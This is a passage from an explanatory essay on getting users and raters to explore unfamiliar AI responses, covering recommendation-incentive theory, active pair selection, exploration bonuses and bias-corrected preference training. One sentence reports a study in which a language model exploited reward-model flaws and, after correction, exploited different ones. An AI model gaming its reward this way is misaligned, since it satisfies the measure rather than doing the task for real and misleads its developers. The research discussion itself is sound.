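They also think advice that everyone has reason to follow should give a more representative sample than payment or reliance on volunteers. Discounts attract people who care about discounts, and relying on volunteers who enjoy experimenting yields data about such volunteers.

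### Beliefs that advice cannot change

No recommendation scheme works unless people think the familiar option might turn out worse than they expect the novel one to be. If their beliefs about the two options are independent, the condition is

$$P\big(\mu_1<\mathbb{E}[\mu_2]\big)>0$$

where $\mu_1$ is the familiar option's average reward and $\mu_2$ is the novel one's. Suppose everyone knew that the familiar option was worth between 0.5 and 0.7. The second agent would realise that no result could have made the novel option look better, and would ignore any advice to try it. The third agent would know that the second had ignored it, and so on down the line. Slivkins proves that a more general form of this condition is both necessary and sufficient for two options.

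The general form covers cases where people's beliefs about the two styles are linked. Suppose people think that an unusual style changes a response's quality by some unknown amount, which is negative on average and unrelated to how good the ordinary style is. Bad results from the ordinary style then lower their opinion of both styles equally, so the developer cannot use those results to argue for the unusual style, however many it collects.

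A familiarity bias makes the condition harder to meet. If agents value the familiar option at 0.05 above its true value, the developer can recommend the novel option to the second agent only when $f$ is below 0.5, and exploration beyond the agent's own interest falls from 25% to 12.5%. With a bias of 0.1, the familiar option can never look worse than the novel one, so advice alone achieves nothing, though a payment could still work.

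### The price of incentives

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, asked how much performance a principal loses because agents must want to follow its recommendations, a loss they call the *price of incentives*. They found that when people's beliefs about each option are independent of their beliefs about the others, the principal can confine most of the loss to an initial phase. After that, it can run Thompson sampling, which recommends each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

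Thompson sampling isn't always incentive-compatible at the start, because an option with little evidence behind it comes up too often. As the principal learns more, it recommends an option mostly when that option really is better, so agents have good reason to follow. Sellke and Slivkins prove that it is enough to have

$$N=C\,\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$$

results for every option. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_i-\mu_j,0)]$ for any two options, $\delta$ is the smallest chance that any option is the best, and $C$ is a constant they don't specify. For a noisy version of the running example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.087 and $\delta$ is 0.4, which gives about 120 results per option, multiplied by $C$. If every option looks equally good at the outset, the principal needs no initial results at all.

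The principal has to fix the date of the switch in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough results, the timing could reveal them, and agents might then refuse advice they would otherwise have followed.

Collecting the initial results through advice is slow. Sellke and Slivkins designed an algorithm in which each trial makes the principal's advice more valuable, so agents will tolerate more exploration later, and the rate of exploration can grow exponentially. The time required still rises exponentially with the strength of people's beliefs. For example, suppose people expect a familiar option to succeed 60% of the time and a novel one 50%, and hold each belief as firmly as if they had seen 100 trials. They would give the novel option about an 8% chance of being better. If they held each belief as firmly as if they had seen 1,000 trials, that chance would be about three in a million,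 and they would take almost any recommendation of the novel option to be an experiment.

This drawback is much smaller if people are sure about only one option. That may well be true of users who know a chatbot's usual style but have no firm opinion about an unusual one. In the running example, suppose everyone knows the familiar option is worth between 0.499 and 0.701. The developer can recommend the novel option to the second agent only 1% of the time, but the thresholds then rise from 0.501 to 0.522, 0.578 and 0.652, and the sixth agent can cover all the remaining values.

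With many options, the initial phase may be long. Sellke (2023), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, extended the Thompson sampling result to options whose rewards depend linearly on $d$ features. The number of initial results required grows only as a power of $d$, but collecting them through advice can take exponentially many rounds in some cases. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) shows that exponentially many rounds are not needed when the options fill a $d$-dimensional ball, though kinds of story are unlikely to do so.

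A developer could avoid the initial phase by paying annotators to try several unusual kinds of response, and then guide ordinary users by advice. Sellke notes that the total payment need not grow with the number of agents. Payment would also help where users' beliefs mean that advice alone could not persuade them to try an unusual option, because they would know that somebody had already tested it.

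### When users can see one another's choices

All these schemes work only if agents don't learn from one another directly. Suppose the third agent in the running example can see which option the second one chose. If it was the familiar option, the third agent knows that $f$ is above 0.6 and that nobody has tried the novel option, so they refuse to try it. Exploration then stops, with a 15% chance that a better option stays untried. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, warn that the earlier schemes fail in this way even if each agent sees only the previous agent's choice. Users of AI models do learn from one another, since they post their results online, compare notes with colleagues and read reviews.

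Bahar and colleagues designed a mediator for agents who see both the previous agent's choice and its result. The risky option initially looks better than the safe one, but agents may abandon it after a few bad results. At first, the mediator watches without interfering. If everyone has tried the risky option and enough of them did well, the mediator sometimes announces this. Otherwise, it starts advising agents to switch whenever the previous agent chose the safe option or had a bad result with the risky one. Agents are willing to switch back to the risky option because they can't rule out that the mediator has seen good results and kept quiet.

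This phase has to end, which slightly upsets the balance of incentives, so the mediator restores it with small payments. The total budget can be as small as the principal likes, though a smaller budget requires more agents. The scheme could help a developer whose promising new feature had an unlucky start. It doesn't solve the running example, because the novel option there looks worse from the beginning.

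### Advice about what to try and advice about what to prefer

Sellke and Slivkins treat getting informative reports from people as outside their scope, but this problem is central for a developer that sees only what raters report.

Advising raters on which response to prefer would bias their labels. Suppose raters pick the unusual one of two equally good responses 43% of the time. If the developer recommends the unusual response and a fifth of raters repeat the recommendation, the recorded share rises to 54%. The reward model would then learn that people prefer unusual responses, although the developer's advice created that majority.

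Like payment for trying a response, advice about which response to try need not have this effect, as long as the rater stays free to judge the response afterwards. For example, a developer might recommend that a user spend an afternoon with a new model. Annotators who already see both responses don't need such advice.

Even so, recommendations of this kind work by changing what people believe about quality. In the running example, recommending the novel option lowers the second agent's estimate of the familiar option from 0.6 to 0.5. If raters' judgments partly reflect what they expected, the recommendation could also affect their labels, especially for poems or advice, where quality is hard to judge. A developer could test for this by giving all raters the same pairs of responses, telling a random half of the raters that the system had recommended one response in each pair, and comparing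 the two groups' choices.

The theory also assumes that each agent arrives once and doesn't know what the familiar option is worth. Someone who has used the same model every day for a year knows its value well. If it is worth 0.65 to her, the developer can't persuade her by hinting that it might be below 0.6. She will follow advice to try something new only if she thinks others have already tried and liked it. So the earliest trials would have to come from newcomers or from people the developer has paid.

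Differences in taste weaken the developer's advantage further, because a user knows her own request better than the developer does. Mansour and colleagues allow advice to depend on characteristics both the principal and the agent can see, such as the kind of task. A preference only the user knows can still give her a good reason to ignore the advice.

### Trust and disclosure

The formal results require agents to understand the policy and to believe that the principal will stick to it. Sellke assumes that they know the algorithm's source code. Mansour and colleagues relax the usual assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs. In one version of their scheme, agents' beliefs can differ as long as they are compatible with the principal's, and agents only have to trust that they are compatible. The principal also has to keep its word. If $f$ is 0.65 and at least three agents are still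 to come after the second, though, the developer would do more good overall by breaking its promise and recommending the novel option anyway.

If users suspect that the developer always recommends the novel option, they may stop following its advice. At a threshold of 0.6, the second agent is only just willing to comply, so any such suspicion would make them refuse. At a threshold of 0.55, the agent would still comply if they thought there was up to a 9% chance that the developer did this, but exploration beyond the agent's own interest would happen only 12.5% of the time. A developer that users distrust can therefore explore very little through advice.

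Real people may depart from the model in other ways. Slivkins mentions that they may dislike being singled out for an experiment, or be reluctant to follow a recommendation without evidence. He points to a scheme by Immorlica and colleagues that shows agents a selection of past results and needs weaker assumptions about how they reason. Mansour and colleagues describe their own proposal for medical trials as "theoretical (and so far, highly idealized)".

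There is some evidence that companies explore in this way. According to Kremer and colleagues, the president of the navigation company Waze acknowledged that its app sometimes recommends a route because it lacks information about that route. Drivers evidently kept using the app, but they may not have known about the policy, and might not have followed the recommendations if they had.

One objection is that the developer withholds information that would change people's choices. When $f$ is 0.58, the developer knows that the familiar option is better for the second agent on average, but recommends the other one. The usual reply is that the policy is public, so people know in advance that some advice is exploratory, and on average they do at least as well by following it as by ignoring it. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, note that medical research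 already works this way. Researchers fix a trial's design in advance and describe it to patients, but keep the interim results secret so that patients and doctors don't become biased towards whichever treatment is ahead.

The reply is correct, but it only compares following the advice with having no information. Some agents would do better if all past results were published. Under the threshold policy, the second and third agents each expect 0.6, the same as they would get by always taking the familiar option. With full publication, they would expect 0.61 and 0.64. The fourth agent does slightly better under the policy, and each later agent gains about 0.05. But an unlucky fourth agent may give up an option worth nearly 0.8 for one that averages 0.5.

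Clinical trials also have safeguards that most AI products lack, such as regulators who require a fixed design and patients who give informed consent. Li and Slivkins say it is fairly safe to assume that those running a clinical trial can conceal information and commit to a policy, but that this is a substantial assumption for recommendation systems. A sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to give users the understanding that the theory requires. A developer could put a plain notice beside each recommendation saying that some suggestions are there to help it learn, publish the rule for making them, and have an outside auditor confirm that it follows that rule. It could also limit exploratory advice to tasks such as choosing a story plan, where a poor suggestion wastes a few minutes, and exclude medical and legal questions, where someone could be harmed because the developer withheld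 what it knew.

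## Choosing the comparisons and correcting the labels instead

Raters judge whatever pairs they are given, so the developer can explore by choosing the pairs, without paying or persuading anyone. This fills gaps in the data, but it doesn't help if raters mark down good but unusual responses. In that case the developer has to change what the model learns from their labels, or get more variety out of the finished model.

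### Picking the most informative pair

An active method samples more than two candidate responses and shows raters the pair whose comparison would be most informative for the reward model, rather than a random pair. This requires a reward model that estimates how uncertain its scores are. One solution is an *ensemble* of many small reward models with different random starting points. They tend to give similar scores to responses like those in the training data and different scores to other responses.

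Suppose every member of the ensemble predicts that raters will choose response A over response B 50% of the time. The reward model is then sure that raters are evenly split, and another label would add little. For a second pair, half the members predict 20% and the other half 80%. The average is again 50%, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth. The algorithm therefore picks the pair with the largest variance across the ensemble:

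$$\max_{A,B}\;\mathrm{Var}_z\big[P_z(A\succ B)\big]$$

where $P_z$ is the prediction of ensemble member $z$. The variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this variance rule against three others. Each rule chose two responses from candidates written by Gemini Nano, a small Google model. A form of Thompson sampling performed best. It picks two ensemble members at random and takes the response each one scores highest. Random sampling needed far more comparisons to reach high performance, and a rule that favoured high-scoring responses but ignored uncertainty also did much worse. The team points out that the variance rule can waste comparisons on refining the score of a response already known to be poor.

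That experiment updated only the reward model. The system answered test prompts by sampling many responses from the fixed language model and returning the one the reward model scored highest.

### Matching 200,000 choices with 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Google DeepMind, updated both models in a later paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained on preferences. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt, and tested four algorithms.

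| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | How it picks each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A newly trained model after every 25,600 choices | Two random samples |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 choices | Two at random from 16 samples |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 choices | The two of 16 samples with the largest variance across an ensemble of 100 |

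The team measured how often each trained model's response beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed algorithm matched the offline one's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

Asghari and colleagues credit the tenfold gain both to choosing pairs and to updating the model that writes the responses, which the offline algorithm never does. In online training, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Before this change, the signal is the response's predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance gets 0.20 and its rival gets −0.20. With a constant of 0.02, these would become 0.22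 and −0.18.

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, in which a million choices would achieve as much as a billion do with the offline algorithm. It extrapolates this from curves fitted to the results. The comparison assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

Every choice in the experiment was made by a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and chose between them using the Bradley–Terry formula. It also judged the final contest against the starting model. The result therefore shows how quickly an algorithm can learn the simulator's preferences, but does not directly measure how people react to unfamiliar responses. If the simulator picked up a familiarity bias from the people whose feedback trained it, a more efficient algorithm would learn that bias sooner.

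### What choosing pairs can miss

The selection rule at least avoids wasting labels on near-duplicates. When Asghari and colleagues asked for the sentiment of a passage about drinking water, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

But the algorithm can choose only from the responses that the language model generates. If the model takes an approach once in 100 answers, larger sets of candidates help, because the approach appears in 15% of sets of 16 and 63% of sets of 100. An approach that it takes once in 10,000 answers appears in only 0.16% of sets of 16. Asghari and colleagues also limited each token to the model's five most probable choices, which rules out some unusual responses altogether. A developer whose model already gives little variety would have to get unusual candidates elsewhere, such as from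 human writers or another model.

The benefit of choosing pairs is also disputed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The models had up to seven billion parameters, and other AI models labelled the pairs. Active selection rarely produced a better model and took about 20 times as long per update. Its clearest benefit was preventing the severe damage that random selection sometimes did to one small model's general abilities.

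The two findings are compatible because the methods differ. Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then took the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward, where the model already strongly favoured one answer. Asghari and colleagues instead chose pairs on which their ensemble's predictions differed. They also found that methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, were not competitive with their own. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and say that others may behave differently. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which also favours pairs with large predicted gaps in quality, reports strong results from fewer labels, so a large gap isn't necessarily a bad criterion.

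### Adding an exploration bonus

A developer can also try to make the language model itself more adventurous by adding a bonus for exploration to the training objective. In the usual theoretical version, the reward model is fitted to

$$\min_r\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)-\kappa\,\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ measures how badly the scores fit the raters' choices and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. The second term favours scores that would let a language model earn a high reward. The hope is that this will raise the scores of responses that raters haven't judged, since the data do little to hold those scores down.

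Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that with the standard KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the trained model. Suppose the reference model gives a conventional response 90% of the time and an unusual one 10%, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The term in brackets can then reach 0.93. Adding 5 to both scores raises it to 5.93, and the bonus rewards that increase. But the gap between the scores is still 1, so the predicted choices and the best language model stay the same.

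The bonus does harm with some other penalties. For example, if the developer reverses the direction of the KL divergence, the bonus is largest when the trained model copies the reference model. If the trained model currently gives the two responses equally often, the bonus pushes up the conventional response nine times as strongly as the unusual one, because the reference model gives the conventional one nine times as often.

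Li and colleagues note that several earlier methods still worked in practice, because their implementations used approximations that departed from the theory. The bonus that Li and colleagues propose lowers the probability of responses that the reference model often gives, which leaves more probability for other responses. They apply it only to responses that lost their comparison, to avoid making the ones raters preferred less likely.

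In tests with a reward model as judge, the gains were modest. Under the standard penalty, the best version raised one model's win rate against its starting point from 78.4% to 81.0%, and another's from 73.1% to 75.0%. The variety of wording barely changed. The bonus helped more with mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. When the trained models got 16 attempts at each problem, the average share they solved at least once across three test sets rose from 57% to 63%.

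The mathematics experiment used a program to check the answers, so an unusual solution that worked counted as correct. Human raters might not recognise that an unusual response is good. The bonus also treats rare responses as untested, although a response can be rare because it is bad.

### Why more comparisons don't remove a bias

Suppose raters choose the more conventional of two equally good responses 57% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the reward model might still score the two as equal. After 10,000, the margin is about one point, and the reward model will score the unusual response lower with high confidence. By then the models in an ensemble would rank such pairs the same way, and the algorithm would stop selecting them for raters to compare.

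More data therefore helps if raters never saw the unusual responses, or if the reward model incorrectly predicted what raters thought of them. If the raters are biased, more data makes the reward model predict the wrong answer with more confidence.

### Subtracting a bias from the labels

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each rater a parameter for how much they favour some attribute of a response, such as length. Rater $k$ chooses A over B with probability

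$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(r_A-r_B)+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B)\right]}}$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is the rater's bias towards it. Training estimates these biases together with the language model. A choice that the rater's bias would explain anyway then teaches the model less, and a choice that goes against the bias teaches it more. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

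The team first tested this on planted biases. They signed each response with a first name more common among women or men and among black or white Americans, and simulated 60 raters who favoured some names. The starting model used women's names half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96% in the smaller of two test models, compared with 55% after the corrected training. Across both models and both attributes, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

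They then used a public dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows how much of the increase the correction should remove, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

That difficulty is general. Suppose Ana chooses the familiar response 57% of the time and Ben 50%. The two responses may be equally good, with only Ana biased towards the familiar one. Or the familiar response may be better by 0.285 on the reward scale, with Ana unbiased and Ben biased against it by that amount. Both explanations predict the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes reveal the *differences* between raters' biases if enough raters judge the same pairs, but that votes cannot separate a bias all raters share from real quality.

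The developer has to settle this some other way. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model. This would prevent further narrowing, but it wouldn't restore variety that the model lost during supervised fine-tuning. The developer can instead set a target rate, or estimate the shared bias from people known to be unbiased. If the attribute is familiarity, the estimate could come from the experiment suggested earlier, which uses conventional and unusual versions of the same response.

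Ferrara and colleagues didn't test familiarity. Their method allows attributes that vary continuously, so a developer could measure familiarity by a response's average log-likelihood per token under a base model. Subtracting the whole HelpSteer estimate would be right only if all of it were bias. If part of it reflects the better quality of likelier text, the corrected training would treat some pairs of responses as equal even though the likelier one was better.

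Correcting one flaw can also introduce or worsen another. When the team used an older method to penalise length at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with formatting such as headings and bullet points rose from 58% to 70%. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on examples of the flaws that a language model had exploited, and the language model then exploited mostly different ones. A developer who corrects for familiarity should therefore check whether the model's answers have become wordier, vaguer or odder instead.

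### Giving novel winners more weight

Another approach is to reward novelty itself. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, multiply each comparison's contribution to DPO by a weight

$$w=\lambda_d\,\text{diversity}+\lambda_n\,\text{novelty}+\lambda_s\,\text{surprise}+\lambda_q\,\text{quality}$$

where the four scores describe the response that won, and the developer chooses the $\lambda$s. Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from other winning responses to the same prompt. Surprise is how improbable it is under a language model, and quality is a reward model's score.

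These weights don't reverse any label. They make a comparison count for more when an unusual response wins it. If raters choose the unusual response with probability $p$, and its wins get $w$ times the weight of the other response's wins, training aims for a preference of

$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If a familiarity bias lowers $p$ to 43%, a weight of 1.33 would restore an even split, but a weight of 2 would raise the unusual response's share to 60%. If the unusual response were really worse and won only 35% of the time, a weight of 2 would still give it a 52% majority. The model would learn to prefer a kind of response that about two-thirds of raters had rejected.

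The automatic scores don't prevent this, because typing errors and non sequiturs are also improbable. The novelty score even counts an unusually monotonous response as novel, because it measures how far the spread of a response's vocabulary differs from that of the others in either direction.

The study trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on 42,058 pairs from human creativity tests. Their outputs became more novel, diverse and surprising on automatic measures, with little loss of measured quality. Adding a quality score to the weights improved quality but reduced the gains in novelty, diversity and surprise. People also judged the new models more creative than several alternatives, and the version without the quality score did best.

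The human evidence is limited to 320 comparisons on four sentence-completion prompts, spread over 20 pairings of models. Each pairing has about 16 comparisons and a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Participants were asked which text was more creative, and the training data also ranked responses by creativity, so the study doesn't show that anyone would prefer to have the new models' answers. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. This may be partly because their data included tests of malevolent creativity.

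### Rewarding variety without scoring novelty

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) changes the KL penalty instead. The penalty has two parts, one that rewards varied output and one that rewards staying close to the reference model, and normally both have the weight $\beta$. If the first part gets its own weight $\eta$, the best model gives a response with probability proportional to

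$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\eta}\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\eta}$$

A familiarity bias of size $\alpha$ changes the exponent on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $(\alpha+\beta)/\eta$. In theory, a developer could cancel the narrowing among equally good responses by setting $\eta=\alpha+\beta$.

The right value of $\eta$ would be hard to find. In the earlier example of conventional and unusual stories, a small bias raised the conventional share from 50% to nearly 95% when $\beta$ was 0.1. If the stories are 100 tokens long, setting $\eta$ to 0.1057 would bring the share back to 50%. Setting it to 0.11 would reduce the share to 12%, and most users would get an unusual story whether or not they wanted one. Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, so the change would probably be smaller, but the developer would still have to tune $\eta$ by measuring what the model writes.

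### Asking the model for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt, which takes less work than changing the labels or the model. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five with their probabilities. The team argues that a narrow model gives the most typical reply to any request. On this account, asking for one joke produces a particular joke, but asking for a distribution produces a varied set because that is the typical reply to such a request.

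*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports part of this account. The models could describe an even distribution, but when researchers asked them to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the replies named the same one. In some cases the gap in log-probability between the favoured option and its rival exceeded 14, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 would halve the gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

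Zhang and colleagues tested their method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each prompt. The table shows how much the responses differed in meaning, averaged over several models, with 100% as the maximum.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
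| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with the new ones. The gains were smaller for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39, and for stories, from 2.74 to 3.06. After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 kept about 67% of the base model's variety in poems with the new prompts, compared with 24% with ordinary ones. *PopGen* (2026) found that asking for a distribution also increased variety when a model had to invent strategies for AI agents.

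But a plain request for five answers achieved most of the gain, ranging from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no clear benefit from also asking for probabilities. They asked models to list as many answers as possible and measured the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the maximum. On open-ended questions, 50 answers from GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain request and 8.7% with the request for probabilities added. Llama 8B scored 10.0% and 9.2%. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama's score slightly and lowered GPT-4o's.

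Long lists also lower the quality of answers. In the same study, switching from one answer per request to a full list doubled the number of distinct answers among 50, from about 14 to 28, but lowered their average quality score from 4.9 to 3.7. On another set of questions, the answers became about two-thirds shorter, and those near the end of a list were worse. Zhang and colleagues also saw quality fall, more in smaller models than in larger ones. Asking the larger models to reason first, or to continue the list over several turns, removed the loss.

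If the developer's reward model chooses among the five answers, any familiarity bias it has learned will favour the conventional one, and much of the variety will disappear before the user sees it. If users choose, they see all five, and the developer learns how often they want something unusual. Developers can also use the method before training, to generate the varied candidates that a selection algorithm needs. Raters would then see more unusual responses, but would still judge them with whatever bias they already had.
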